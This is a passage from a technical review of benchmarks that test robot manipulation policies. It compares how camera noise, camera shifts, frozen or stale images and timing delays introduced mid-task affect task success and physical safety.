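| π0.5 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| VLA-JEPA | 7 | 3.0 | 2.96 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 | 3.5 | 3.59 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.60 |
| Fast-WAM | 16 | 7.5 | 7.24 |
| Cosmos Policy | 16 | 7.5 | 7.47 |

At 20 steps a second, seven stale actions last about a third of a second. An obvious remedy is to query the policy more often, which Zhang and colleagues tried on 800 of the pairs. Each entry gives success without the change, then with it.

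| Actions per query | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9% → 10.8% | 74.1% → 61.1% | 61.2% → 41.9% | 38.2% → 18.2% |
| 4 | 40.0% → 19.0% | 77.2% → 64.1% | 66.2% → 48.2% | 47.4% → 25.0% |
| 8 | 52.4% → 29.5% | 80.0% → 67.2% | 69.2% → 51.4% | 47.6% → 28.0% |
| 12 | 57.6% → 34.6% | – | 65.5% → 53.2% | 46.8% → 26.4% |
| 16 | 60.4% → 39.2% | – | 66.1% → 50.8% | 43.9% → 25.9% |

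All four policies had their lowest success rates when queried every two actions, with or without the change. This would fit Kim and colleagues' suggestion that action chunks reduce compounding errors. X-VLA's smallest loss, 11.1 points, also came at two actions per query, but only because it rarely succeeded there even without the change. For X-VLA and GR00T, the number of actions predicted per query changed along with the number executed, so their results don't isolate the effect of querying more often.

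### Repairing the images after noise begins

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether image repair could reduce the drop in performance caused by sudden noise. Their module needs no training and processes each image separately. It estimates the pixel noise and detects black rectangles. If the noise estimate reaches 12 on the 0–255 scale, or the rectangles cover at least 3.5% of the image, the module fills the black areas from the surrounding pixels and smooths the image while preserving edges. Otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged.

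X-VLA succeeded in 66.7% of 300 cases without the added noise and 40.7% with it. The module raised success with noise to 47.7%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. With the module, 33 failures became successes and 12 successes became failures, a net gain of seven points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3).

The module switched on at every new query after the noise began, and at only 1.4% of queries in the unchanged runs. Repairing every image regardless of its quality gave almost the same result, 47.3%. The remaining 19-point gap must therefore have causes other than missed noise, such as detail that simple smoothing can't restore.

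### A changed camera view from reset or mid-task

Comparing two runs shows how much harm a sudden change does, but not whether the suddenness matters, because a policy might do just as badly if the camera had been in the new position from the start. Zhang and colleagues checked this for three policies, using all 1,000 camera-shift cases.

| Policy | Original view | New view from reset | New view mid-task |
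|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the view changed mid-task than when it was new from reset, probably because the robot had already approached the object using the familiar view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded with the original view and with the mid-task shift but failed with the new view from reset. In 74 of those failures, the hand never came within 18 centimetres of the object.

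A mid-task change can still cause failures of its own. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with the original view and with the new view in place from reset, but failed when the view changed mid-task. In 13 of these, the robot executed no stale actions, so stale actions can't explain every failure.

Changing the camera view from reset onward alters the robot's whole path. This test covers only one type of change, but CALVIN-MAX extends the comparison to ten types and ten policies.

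### Three runs on a chain of instructions

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a table with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and lights. The robot receives five written instructions in a row, such as moving a block and then switching off a light, and each begins wherever the previous one left the robot and the objects. It has 360 steps for each instruction, and the chain ends at the first failure. Pakdamansavoji introduces one change during one of the five instructions and runs every case three times:

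- **Base:** nothing changes.
- **Pre:** the change is in place when the affected instruction begins.
- **Mid:** the same change arrives while the robot is carrying out that instruction, usually when the gripper first comes within six centimetres of the relevant object.

All actions before the affected instruction are identical in the three runs, so the robot begins it from the same state. Let B, P and M be the success rates on that instruction in Base, Pre and Mid. Adding and subtracting P splits the total loss into two parts:

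M − B = (P − B) + (M − P).

P − B is the configuration effect, the difference in performance when the changed conditions are present from the start of the instruction. M − P is the timing effect. It is negative if a change does more harm when it arrives mid-motion than when it is present from the start, and positive if it does less.

For the camera shift, X-VLA completed the affected instruction in 82.8% of Base runs, 49.4% of Pre runs and 63.8% of Mid runs.

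- Configuration effect: 49.4 − 82.8 = −33.4 points
- Timing effect: 63.8 − 49.4 = +14.4 points
- Total: −33.4 + 14.4 = −19.0 points

Comparing only Mid with Base would show a 19-point loss, but not that the loss is much larger when the new view is present from the start.

The timing effect is the net result of factors that help and hurt the robot. In Mid, the robot has already made progress when the change happens, but it has fewer steps left and may still have actions queued from before the change.

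Restoring a saved simulator state does not reproduce it exactly, as Wu and colleagues found with LIBERO. In CALVIN, objects can end up a centimetre out of place, so Pakdamansavoji replays every run from the initial reset. Of 293 test runs with no changes, 290 had the same outcome as Base on every instruction.

### Changes to what the robot sees do less harm mid-motion

Pakdamansavoji formed the main hypotheses on 672 cases, recorded them internally, and then tested them on 1,526 new cases for each of ten policies. Of these new cases, 1,377 use one of LIBERO-MAX's eight types of change, adapted to CALVIN. The table shows the results for these eight types, averaged over the ten policies, in whole percentage points.

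| Change | Configuration effect | Timing effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | −16 | +6 | −10 |
| Irrelevant objects | −7 | +5 | −2 |
| Camera shift | −8 | +3 | −5 |
| Lighting | −8 | +3 | −5 |
| Colours | −10 | +2 | −8 |
| Target moves | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Destination moves | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Obstacle | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The five changes that mainly affect what the robot sees did less harm when they arrived mid-motion than when they were already in place. Counting only cases where the change actually took place, the drop in performance was 5.4 points smaller for mid-motion changes (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.4). The estimated drop was smaller for all ten policies, though π0.5's difference could be due to chance.

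The timing of physical changes had no detectable effect. These changes were moving the target or destination, adding an obstacle, pushing the arm, and making the gripper lose its object. The estimated effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9, so changes that arrive mid-motion could still do slightly more harm.

The 6.0-point difference between the two groups is clear for the ten policies together (interval 4.1 to 7.9) but statistically significant for only four individually. The groups are also not perfectly matched, because the planned change took place in 74% of perceptual cases but only 52% of the physical ones among the eight types. Changes that failed often did so because the simulator had no valid place to put an object.

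Averaged over the eight types in the table, the ten policies lost 4.4 to 9.9 points in Mid. These losses are much smaller than LIBERO-MAX's, partly because they include many cases in which no change occurred. Counting only cases with a change, the losses are about 6 to 17 points. CALVIN's short, separately scored instructions may also contribute to the difference.

CALVIN-MAX adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale, and covers 10% of the image. The noise affects only the scene camera in half of the cases and both cameras in the other half. The average loss in Mid was 4.9 points with one noisy camera and 15.2 with two. LIBERO-Plus leaves the wrist camera clean, so it may substantially underestimate the harm from noise that affects both cameras.

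### Rewinding the robot

When noise begins in Mid, the arm is already partway to its goal, and the policy may have a queue of actions planned from a clean image. In one example, the arm had reached a light switch when the noise began, and it turned off the light within 15 steps. In Pre, with the same noise from the start of the instruction, the arm had not turned off the light after 100 steps.

To test whether this progress explains the benefit, Pakdamansavoji reran the perceptual cases with a rewind. When the conditions changed, the simulator returned the arm to its position at the start of the instruction and reset the policy's memory, but left the new conditions in place. Every policy did worse with the rewind than in Mid, by 3.0 to 20.4 points.

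If progress were the only difference, the rewound run should also succeed as often as Pre. MoDE, X-VLA and Seer-Large matched Pre within the planned margin of three points. The other seven policies fell short partly because the rewound robot had to restart the instruction with only the remaining steps, typically 28 to 66 fewer than in Pre. In an exploratory analysis that gave both runs the same number of steps, their success rates were within two points of each other for nine of the ten policies. π0.5 is weak evidence either way, because the benefit to be removed was only 0.2 points in these cases.

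Another test discarded the queued actions but left the arm where it was. For X-VLA, which executes 20 actions per query in CALVIN, this removed 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which Mid beat the rewound run. So although old actions steer the robot towards the wrong place if the target has moved, they may be better than any new plan if only the image has deteriorated. SALT, the adaptation method from Lee and colleagues, uses leftover actions as a guide for the same reason. Four of the policies execute one action per query and so have no queue, but they still did 4.0 to 8.1 points better in Mid than after a rewind.

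Progress on the task didn't give a similar advantage when a block moved. Outdated plans don't seem to be the main reason, since the gripper passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failures and usually turned towards the new position within a few steps.

### Stronger noise and different onsets

In smaller exploratory tests, Pakdamansavoji raised the noise to four times its default strength. At that strength, the noise covers 40% of the scene camera's image and leaves the wrist camera's image clean. Each policy ran 60 cases.

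| Policy | Cameras used | No noise | From the start of the instruction | Mid-motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | Scene and wrist | 88% | 37% | 70% |
| Seer-Large | Scene and wrist | 87% | 67% | 78% |
| X-VLA | Scene and wrist | 85% | 23% | 28% |
| MoDE | Scene and wrist | 80% | 35% | 65% |
| π0.5 | Scene and wrist | 78% | 48% | 65% |
| UniVLA | Scene | 68% | 5% | 10% |
| GR-1 | Scene and wrist | 63% | 58% | 58% |
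| OpenVLA-OFT | Scene | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| RoboFlamingo | Scene and wrist | 48% | 17% | 20% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | Scene and wrist, with depth | 43% | 18% | 32% |

Starting the perturbation mid-motion avoided 53% to 67% of the loss for five policies, but only 8% to 13% for X-VLA, UniVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and RoboFlamingo. Access to a second camera doesn't explain the difference, because X-VLA and RoboFlamingo have a clean image from one while UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT don't. With 60 cases each, the individual percentages are very uncertain.

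Progress seems to help X-VLA less when the perturbation is very strong. Its timing effect was +16 points at twice the default strength but only +6 at four times. Once the scene image is poor enough, the policy may be unable to finish even a nearly complete motion.

A further test of FLOWER, MoDE and X-VLA varied when default-strength noise began during an instruction, with 100 cases per onset. The policies lost 6 to 15 points when the noise began at the start of the instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after the gripper had touched the object. This suggests the policies need a clear scene image most while approaching the object. But the noise always lasted to the end, so a later onset also meant a shorter exposure, and the mix of tasks differed between onsets.

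### The cost to the next instruction

Policies were more likely to fail the next instruction after a mid-task change, even when they completed the affected one. Pakdamansavoji compared cases in which the policy completed the affected instruction in both Base and Mid. Success on the next instruction was lower in Mid for all ten policies. The drop ranged from 5.0 points (Seer-Large, 93.6% to 88.6%) to 16.8 points (UniVLA, 89.0% to 72.2%).

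The likely cause is that the changed conditions persisted, not that they began suddenly. When the affected instruction succeeded in all three runs, the next one succeeded on average 85.5% of the time in Base, 78.0% in Pre and 77.5% in Mid. A robot that is halfway to a switch when noise begins has already done part of that instruction without noise, but it has to carry out all of the next one under noise, as it would in Pre.

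This comparison includes only cases in which the policy completed the affected instruction, and the robot and objects may end that instruction in slightly different positions in each run.

### Sudden onset without recovery

Neither benchmark's main results show how a policy handles a brief camera fault. In LIBERO-MAX, the noise starts abruptly and lasts until the episode ends. In CALVIN-MAX, it lasts until the end of the chain, which can be several instructions later. A policy that fails in these tests might have recovered if the image had cleared after a second. A policy that continues safely for a moment on stale actions gets no credit if it fails later. LIBERO-MAX also starts every change before the grasp, so its results don't cover noise that begins while the robot is carrying something.

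Pakdamansavoji ran a small exploratory test of a temporary change, in which a block moved and returned to its original position ten steps later. X-VLA's success fell by 11.6 points, compared with 30.2 when the block did not return. FLOWER and MoDE also lost less when the block returned, but with fewer than 50 cases each, those differences could be due to chance. The camera images were accurate throughout, so the test provides little evidence about how a policy would respond when a corrupted image clears.

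## Static, temporary and delayed faults compared: LIBERO-Pro2.0 and LIBERO-VPro

Most of the mid-task changes made by Zhang and colleagues and by Pakdamansavoji lasted until the end of the task. Two other benchmarks built on LIBERO also include temporary camera faults and images that arrive late. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, has 22 shifts that begin before the episode and 20 that a trigger introduces during it. *LIBERO-VPro*, from September 2026, briefly corrupts images, removes one camera's view, or gives the policy old images.

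### What the observation faults do

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies (twelve VLAs, three WAMs and two policies trained for robustness) on eight tasks, two from each of four suites. Its own training data excludes these tasks, but the policies may have learned the unperturbed versions from LIBERO's demonstrations. Most single-suite scores are multiples of 1/60, which is consistent with 30 episodes per task. With that many episodes, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points for one suite and 6 for all four combined, if the episodes are independent.

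The benchmark groups its shifts into six categories. These are the ones it calls observation shifts, where S means static and D means introduced at run time:

| Code | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| S15 | Offsets a camera's position or angle, or the calibration between cameras | Whole episode |
| S16 | Changes the field of view, resolution, cropping or lens distortion | Whole episode |
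| S19 | Adds compression artefacts, noise, blur or exposure errors, or removes depth readings | Whole episode |
| D10 | Drops, repeats or freezes frames | A window set for each case |
| D11 | Shifts the timestamps of one type of input, or freezes it while others may keep updating | A window set for each case |
| D12 | Delays the images or the policy's output | A temporary spike, then normal timing |
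| D13 | Delays arm and gripper commands by different amounts | A window set for each case |

The definitions don't give window lengths in steps or seconds, so readers can't work out how many queries a runtime fault affects. D13 doesn't alter the images. D07, which moves a camera, and D08, which cuts off one camera's feed and later restores it, do affect the cameras but are in the "environment" category instead. The observation score therefore doesn't fully measure how well a policy copes with camera faults.

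### Rankings that depend on which faults are in the group

The rankings of the 17 policies differ greatly between static and runtime observation shifts:

| Policy | Static success | Static rank | Runtime success | Runtime rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy (WAM) | 70.8% | 1 | 87.9% | 5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 65.1% | 3 | 90.3% | 4 |
| π0 | 60.0% | 4 | 52.7% | 16 |
| X-VLA | 49.3% | 7 | 93.6% | 1 |
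| π0.5 | 43.3% | 11 | 86.6% | 6 |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 35.7% | 15 | 90.5% | 3 |
| Fast-WAM | 5.2% | 17 | 90.7% | 2 |

Fast-WAM ranks last on static shifts and second on runtime ones. The two groups contain different faults, so these rankings don't establish that it copes well with sudden faults and badly with lasting ones. Fast-WAM averaged 0% with a displaced camera (S15), 5.8% with changed image formation (S16) and 9.8% with degraded image quality (S19). None of the runtime observation shifts moves a camera or adds noise or blur.

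Fast-WAM almost always failed when Zhang and colleagues introduced noise mid-task, so timing probably doesn't protect it. Its weakness to degraded image quality is unusual, since 15 of the other 16 policies lost about five points or less under S19.

### Matching static and runtime faults

A fairer comparison pairs each static shift with a similar runtime one. The table shows two such pairs, averaged over the four suites. In the second pair, an object blocks the scene camera's view of the target, either for the whole episode (S12) or temporarily (D04).

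| Policy | Camera moved, static | Camera moved, runtime | Target hidden, whole episode | Target hidden, temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 6.3% | 60.8% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 38.3% | 75.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| π0 | 58.8% | 57.5% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 16.3% | 76.7% | 92.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.4% | 38.3% | 66.3% | 95.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 65.0% | 84.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% |
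| UniVLA | 43.3% | 75.4% | 0.4% | 39.2% |
| OpenVLA | 20.0% | 35.0% | 0% | 26.3% |

Sixteen of the 17 policies did better when the camera moved at run time than when the camera fault was present from the start, and π0 did about equally well in both cases. This fits the positive timing effect that Pakdamansavoji found for camera shifts. But the paired faults differ in more than their onset. The static version can change a camera's angle or calibration and always lasts the whole episode, while the runtime version changes the camera's position and can be a brief shake. Zhang and colleagues used the same new view at both onsets, so their smaller test of three policies isolates timing better.

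The average also hides large differences between suites. LingBot-VA's success rate with a moved camera rose from 5.0% to 83.3% on LIBERO-Object but stayed at zero on LIBERO-Goal.

With a displaced camera in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT scored 65.0% without a wrist camera and 15.4% with one. In LIBERO-Plus, which moves only the scene camera, having a wrist camera helped a lot. The affected camera varies from case to case in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, and the results probably differ because some cases displace the wrist camera.

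The two occlusion conditions give clearer evidence about the effect of duration. OpenVLA, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, which all rely on the scene camera alone, almost never succeeded when an object hid the target throughout the episode, but succeeded in 26% to 68% of episodes when the object moved away. Cosmos Policy, which also has a wrist camera, did well in both conditions.

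Moving the destination had the opposite effect on LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the destination was in a new place from the start and 29.2% when it moved mid-task. Moving the destination is a physical change, and the robot may already be carrying the object towards the old place when it happens.

Training on perturbed tasks helped only a little with moved cameras. After further training on 1,600 demonstrations, half of them with perturbations, π0.5's average success rate over the two camera conditions rose from 8.1% to 20.8%. The same training raised its success rate with an obstacle in the robot's path from 19.8% to 96.3%.

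### Live and frozen images

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tests whether new images help a policy respond to a runtime change. In the "live" condition, the policy keeps receiving whatever the cameras deliver. In the "freeze" condition, the last image from before the change stays in place for one-eighth of the inference steps that the policy needs for an unperturbed task. Both conditions also have a control run without the change. The feedback contrast is

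G = (S₁,live − S₁,freeze) − (S₀,live − S₀,freeze),

where S is the success rate, 1 means that the change occurs, and 0 means that it doesn't. G is positive if live images help more than usual when something changes.

For π0.5, with one camera's feed cut off at run time (D08):

- Benefit of live images during the fault: 65.8 − 83.8 = −18.0 points
- Normal benefit of live images: 93.3 − 85.6 = 7.7 points
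- Feedback contrast: −18.0 − 7.7 = −25.7 points

Live images gave worse results during this fault because the "live" feed included the failed camera, while the freeze replaced it with the last good frame. Anchor-Align, one of the policies trained for robustness, gained about as much from the freeze as π0.5, and Cosmos Policy gained nine points. Fast-WAM gained less than one point, and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15 points. Many policies may therefore do better during a short outage if they keep receiving the last good image instead of a dead feed. Jiang similarly found that short freezes did much less harm than blank frames. Success rates don't show whether a frozen feed leads to collisions or dropped objects, which Suh and colleagues measure.

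The contrast G can be misleading when a change makes nearly every episode fail. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and none with frozen ones, so live images added 5.4 points. They usually added 97.1 − 45.6 = 51.5 points, so G was 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1. But live images couldn't have added more than 5.4 points when the target moved, because the success rate with them was only 5.4%. The four success rates are easier to interpret than G alone.

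The control runs are useful in their own right, because they show the effect of a freeze with no other fault. The freeze begins at the moment when the corresponding change would have happened:

| Policy | No freeze | Freeze during the approach | Freeze before placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 78.1% | 56.9% |
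| Fast-WAM | 97.8% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 93.1% | 74.4% |

For each policy, the freeze lasts equally long at both moments. Every policy did worse when the freeze came just before placing the object, even though it had already completed more of the task by then. Fast-WAM lost about 5 points with the earlier freeze and 45 with the later one. The rates are consistent with 160 episodes per condition. If that is the number, Fast-WAM's difference is far too large to be chance, but π0.5's seven-point difference could be.

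### Pausing and replaying

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested three responses to each runtime change: pausing the robot, replaying actions from an unperturbed run, and returning the arm to its position before the change. The table shows the average effect of pausing over all 20 runtime changes, then success rates for two of those changes.

| Policy | Average effect of pausing | Camera cut off: continue | Camera cut off: pause | Camera cut off: replay | Target moved: continue | Target moved: pause | Target moved: replay |
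|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | −15.7 | 56.7% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 5.4% | 48.1% | 0% |
| π0.5 | +18.9 | 65.8% | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.4% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Anchor-Align | +28.1 | 39.2% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 16.3% | 89.4% | 0.6% |
| Fast-WAM | +24.3 | 89.7% | 95.6% | 99.4% | 20.7% | 92.5% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | +26.0 | 80.8% | 98.1% | 100% | 21.7% | 98.1% | 0% |

Pausing raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies and lowered it by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. But the individual results suggest that these averages should be interpreted narrowly. With pausing, π0.5 succeeded in exactly 93.1% of episodes under each of ten faults, including a lost camera, changed lighting and repeated commands, which is almost its success rate without any fault. Pausing also nearly eliminated the harm from moving the target, although waiting wouldn't normally help if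 the target stayed where it was moved.

The gains most likely occurred because the changes were over, or no longer affected the policy, when the robot resumed. If so, they came from waiting for a temporary fault to end, and wouldn't apply to a camera that has failed permanently. OpenVLA-OFT's losses seem to come from the pause itself, since its success rate was about 48% under every fault but one.

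Replaying recorded actions worked almost every time for three policies when a camera failed, and almost never when the target moved. A camera fault leaves the objects where they were, so a suitable recorded motion still works. Returning the arm to its earlier position changed the average by at most 2.5 points for four policies, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average by 31.6 points.

### Brief corruption, missing views and stale images

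*LIBERO-VPro* ran three VLAs and three WAMs on all 40 tasks in the four suites, with ten trials per case, for a total of about 196,000 episodes. Three of its twelve categories concern faults in the camera feed:

- **Temporary corruption** replaces whole frames with black images or noise, either at a chosen frequency or during one phase of the task.
- **View unavailability** removes the image from one camera. The policy receives only the other view, or a constant image or a copy of the other view in place of the missing one.
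- **Camera staleness** gives the policy old images from one camera while the other stays current. The images have one of three fixed delays, freeze, or replay an earlier part of the feed.

| Policy | Normal | Temporary corruption | One view unavailable | One view stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 76.4% | 29.3% | 24.0% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 70.9% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 82.8% | 22.7% | 20.5% |
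| Fast-WAM | 98.8% | 81.3% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | 97.0% | 67.9% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| LaWAM (WAM) | 98.5% | 86.0% | 18.0% | 16.6% |

All six policies did far better under temporary corruption than with a missing or stale view. Duration may explain the gap, but the conditions also differ in content, so the effect of duration can't be isolated from the table. LaWAM had the highest success rate under temporary corruption and the lowest with a stale view.

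The effects also depend on which camera has the fault:

| Policy | Scene view missing | Scene view stale | Wrist view missing | Wrist view stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 43.2% | 37.2% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| π0 | 48.8% | 32.9% | 7.6% | 21.2% |
| π0.5 | 43.3% | 21.4% | 2.2% | 19.7% |
| Fast-WAM | 19.7% | 21.7% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 40.6% | 55.8% | 1.4% | 13.3% |
| LaWAM | 0.9% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 23.3% |

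Five policies depended more on the wrist camera, while LaWAM depended more on the scene camera. The three VLAs did worse with a stale scene image than with none. π0.5 succeeded twice as often without a scene image as with a stale one, perhaps because the stale image conflicted with the current wrist image. The three WAMs did at least as well with a stale scene image as with none.

In the control runs in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a freeze during the approach or before placing lowered π0.5's success much less, by 6 to 13 points. Those freezes lasted only part of the episode, so the two results don't conflict.

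*LIBERO-VPro* doesn't report separate scores for the three delays, freezing, and replay, so its averages can't show how old an image can be before a policy fails.

The harm from temporary corruption also depended on when it occurred. It was relatively small during the grasp and larger during the reach, during transport and just before placing. OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive early in the task, while π0 and LaWAM were more sensitive after the grasp. If the corruption lasted for a whole phase, differences in phase length could explain part of this pattern. But the greater harm just before placing agrees with the freeze results above, where the duration was the same at both moments.

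Another test suggests that the policies need the images more for seeing the gripper and its points of contact than for seeing the target object. Success stayed at 81% to 93% when the target was hidden, but fell to between 16% and 72% when the gripper or the places where it touches things were hidden. Hiding the gripper did the most harm to all six policies. This fits the evidence from Cui and colleagues that OpenVLA-OFT locates its own arm mainly from images. An outdated image shows the arm in the wrong place even if the target hasn't moved.

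A WAM that predicts future images could in principle use them when its cameras fail. The benchmark tested this on LingBot-VA by providing a real image only at the start and then feeding the model its own predictions. Average success fell from 97.0% to 53.8%. Success was 81.0% on LIBERO-Goal but 22.0% on LIBERO-Long, probably because prediction errors have more time to build up in long tasks.

### How delayed images cause errors

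Ordinary LIBERO tests hide the effect of slow computation, because the simulator waits for the policy and the objects stay still until something touches them. To measure this effect, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, made the targets move. They define staleness as the average time between capturing an image and executing an action based on it. If the robot executes H actions per query and computation takes L control steps, during which the robot waits, the staleness is

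(H − 1)/2 + L steps.

If the policy executes five actions per query, each action takes 50 milliseconds and computation takes 100 milliseconds, L is 2 and the staleness is four steps, or 0.2 seconds. Half of that delay comes from executing several actions per query, so it would remain even if computation were instantaneous.

With targets moving at ten centimetres a second, a computation time of 100 milliseconds reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. The target moves one centimetre in that time, so the harm depends on how precise the robot must be. Pausing to compute also hurts performance, especially in tasks that need continuous motion, such as opening a drawer in a moving cabinet. Computing the next actions while the robot keeps moving avoids the pauses, but the policy must then allow for motion after it receives the image.

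Old images can lower a policy's success rate even when the objects are still. *Homeward* (2026), a method for correcting images from a moved camera, compares two ways of handling a delay of 0.25 seconds. When the arm held still during the delay, success with the method changed by at most 3.3 points, even though the camera kept drifting. When the arm kept moving and acted on old images, policies without the correction lost 15 to 48 points, and corrected ones lost 38 to 70. Acting on an old image can fail because the policy may repeat a movement that the arm has already made. If the image shows the hand four centimetres short of the cup and the hand has since covered that distance, another four centimetres will take it past the cup.

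Permanent timing faults in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* appear to be much worse than brief ones. Under S20, which changes the timing for the whole episode, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5% of episodes. Under the temporary latency spike, D12, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.6% and π0.5 in 87.5%. But S20 can be a fixed delay, a different control rate or a different number of actions per query. Cui and colleagues found that a slower control rate alone made most episodes fail, so the S20 result can't be attributed to delay.

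Delays on real robots are often shorter than a quarter of a second but can still reduce performance. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a delay of about 40 milliseconds from camera to action on a robot arm, including 5 milliseconds for the policy's computation. The arm moved smoothly at that delay, but its performance fell substantially when the computation took 60 milliseconds.

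*Reflex* (2026) measured a delay of 69 to 94 milliseconds between taking an image and using it for control on a humanoid robot that catches objects. In simulation, adding 60 milliseconds of delay reduced the catch rate from 88.4% to 72.7%, and adding 120 reduced it to 32.3%. A controller trained without varied delays did worse at every delay.

### Two hundred trials on a real arm

*LIBERO-VPro* repeated four of its conditions on a Franka Research 3 arm, using π0.5 and LaWAM. One task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, and the other was to move an object across the table. The results table gives successes out of ten.

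| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | LaWAM, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scene camera delayed by one query cycle | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Target hidden in the scene view only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the scene camera's image was black, the arm succeeded in only one of 40 trials, although the wrist camera still worked. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 43.3% of episodes without the scene view. Suh and colleagues found that a different arm usually succeeded with a black scene image. The three results suggest that how much a working second camera helps depends heavily on the robot, the training and the task.

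Delaying the scene camera had no measurable effect on π0.5 in the move task but caused it to fail eight of ten pick-and-place trials. Moving the object takes fewer stages than picking and placing it, so an outdated image has fewer chances to cause an error. Ten trials are too few to measure these rates precisely, but the difference between ten successes and two is very unlikely to be due to chance.

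### Checking the fault that the robot receives

A benchmark can request a severe delay and deliver a mild one. This happened in October 2026 to Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, a set of fault tests for a simulated arm that picks up a block and places it in a marked zone. The arm's planner receives the coordinates of the blocks instead of camera images. The sensor-lag test gives it old coordinates, with a requested delay in seconds of

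0.10 + 1.40 × I,

where the severity I is 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The requested delays are therefore about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds.

However, the planner reads the coordinates only once, after the simulation has run for half a second to let the blocks settle. The test takes old coordinates from a memory that holds no more than that half-second, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds at all three severities. During that time, the target block dropped 2.5 centimetres onto the table. The gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 centimetres, and the arm succeeded in all 15 trials with each of two planners.

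The test shows only that the arm can pick up a block when its starting height is wrong by 2.5 centimetres. The requested delays and success rates alone could wrongly suggest that the arm tolerates a lag of 1.5 seconds and that severity makes no difference. Joy found the problem by recording the delay and the position error in each run. A policy that takes in new images throughout the task could respond very differently to the same half-second delay.

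Camera tests need the same check. The reviewers of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* went through about 19,800 recordings to confirm that each perturbation worked, and consulted the execution logs for some timing faults. But they made these recordings with π0.5, and a brief fault that affects one of π0.5's queries could fall between the queries of a policy that is queried less often. Fast-WAM may be such a policy, since it uses 32-action chunks. Its 96.0% success with dropped, repeated or frozen frames might mean that it handles them well or that it received few of them. Recording the age and condition of the image at every query would distinguish these explanations.

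## Cameras that go black or freeze: effects on success and physical safety

Most of the experiments so far count only how often the robot completes its task. When a camera fails, the way the robot fails also matters. An arm that stops above the table does little harm, but one that keeps moving may knock over a glass or press against somebody's hand. Suh and colleagues measured both success and physical side effects after replacing one camera's images with black frames or a single frozen frame.

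Suh and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO with a fault in either the scene camera or the wrist camera, while the other camera kept working. Some faults began at reset, and others began up to half a second after the gripper closed. Every fault lasted until the end of the episode, so the experiments don't show whether a robot recovers when the feed returns. They also trained separate versions of each model with and without proprioception. The table gives success rates for faults that began at reset, measured over 450 episodes per condition.

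| Policy | Proprioception | Clean | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0% |
| GR00T | No | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |

A frozen image lowered success at least as much as a black one in every case. But Jiang found that freezing the image did much less harm than blacking it out in bursts of about four control steps. Both results make sense if a freeze does more harm as the frame gets older.

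### Measuring physical harm

Suh and colleagues recorded six kinds of physical event at every control step:

| Measure | What counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The robot touches something other than the target or the table | Share of steps |
| Object disturbance | Another object stays more than 2 cm from its starting position for six steps | Share of episodes |
| Sustained force | The largest contact force exceeds 100 newtons for five steps | Share of episodes |
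| Excessive joint speed | An arm joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit | Share of episodes |
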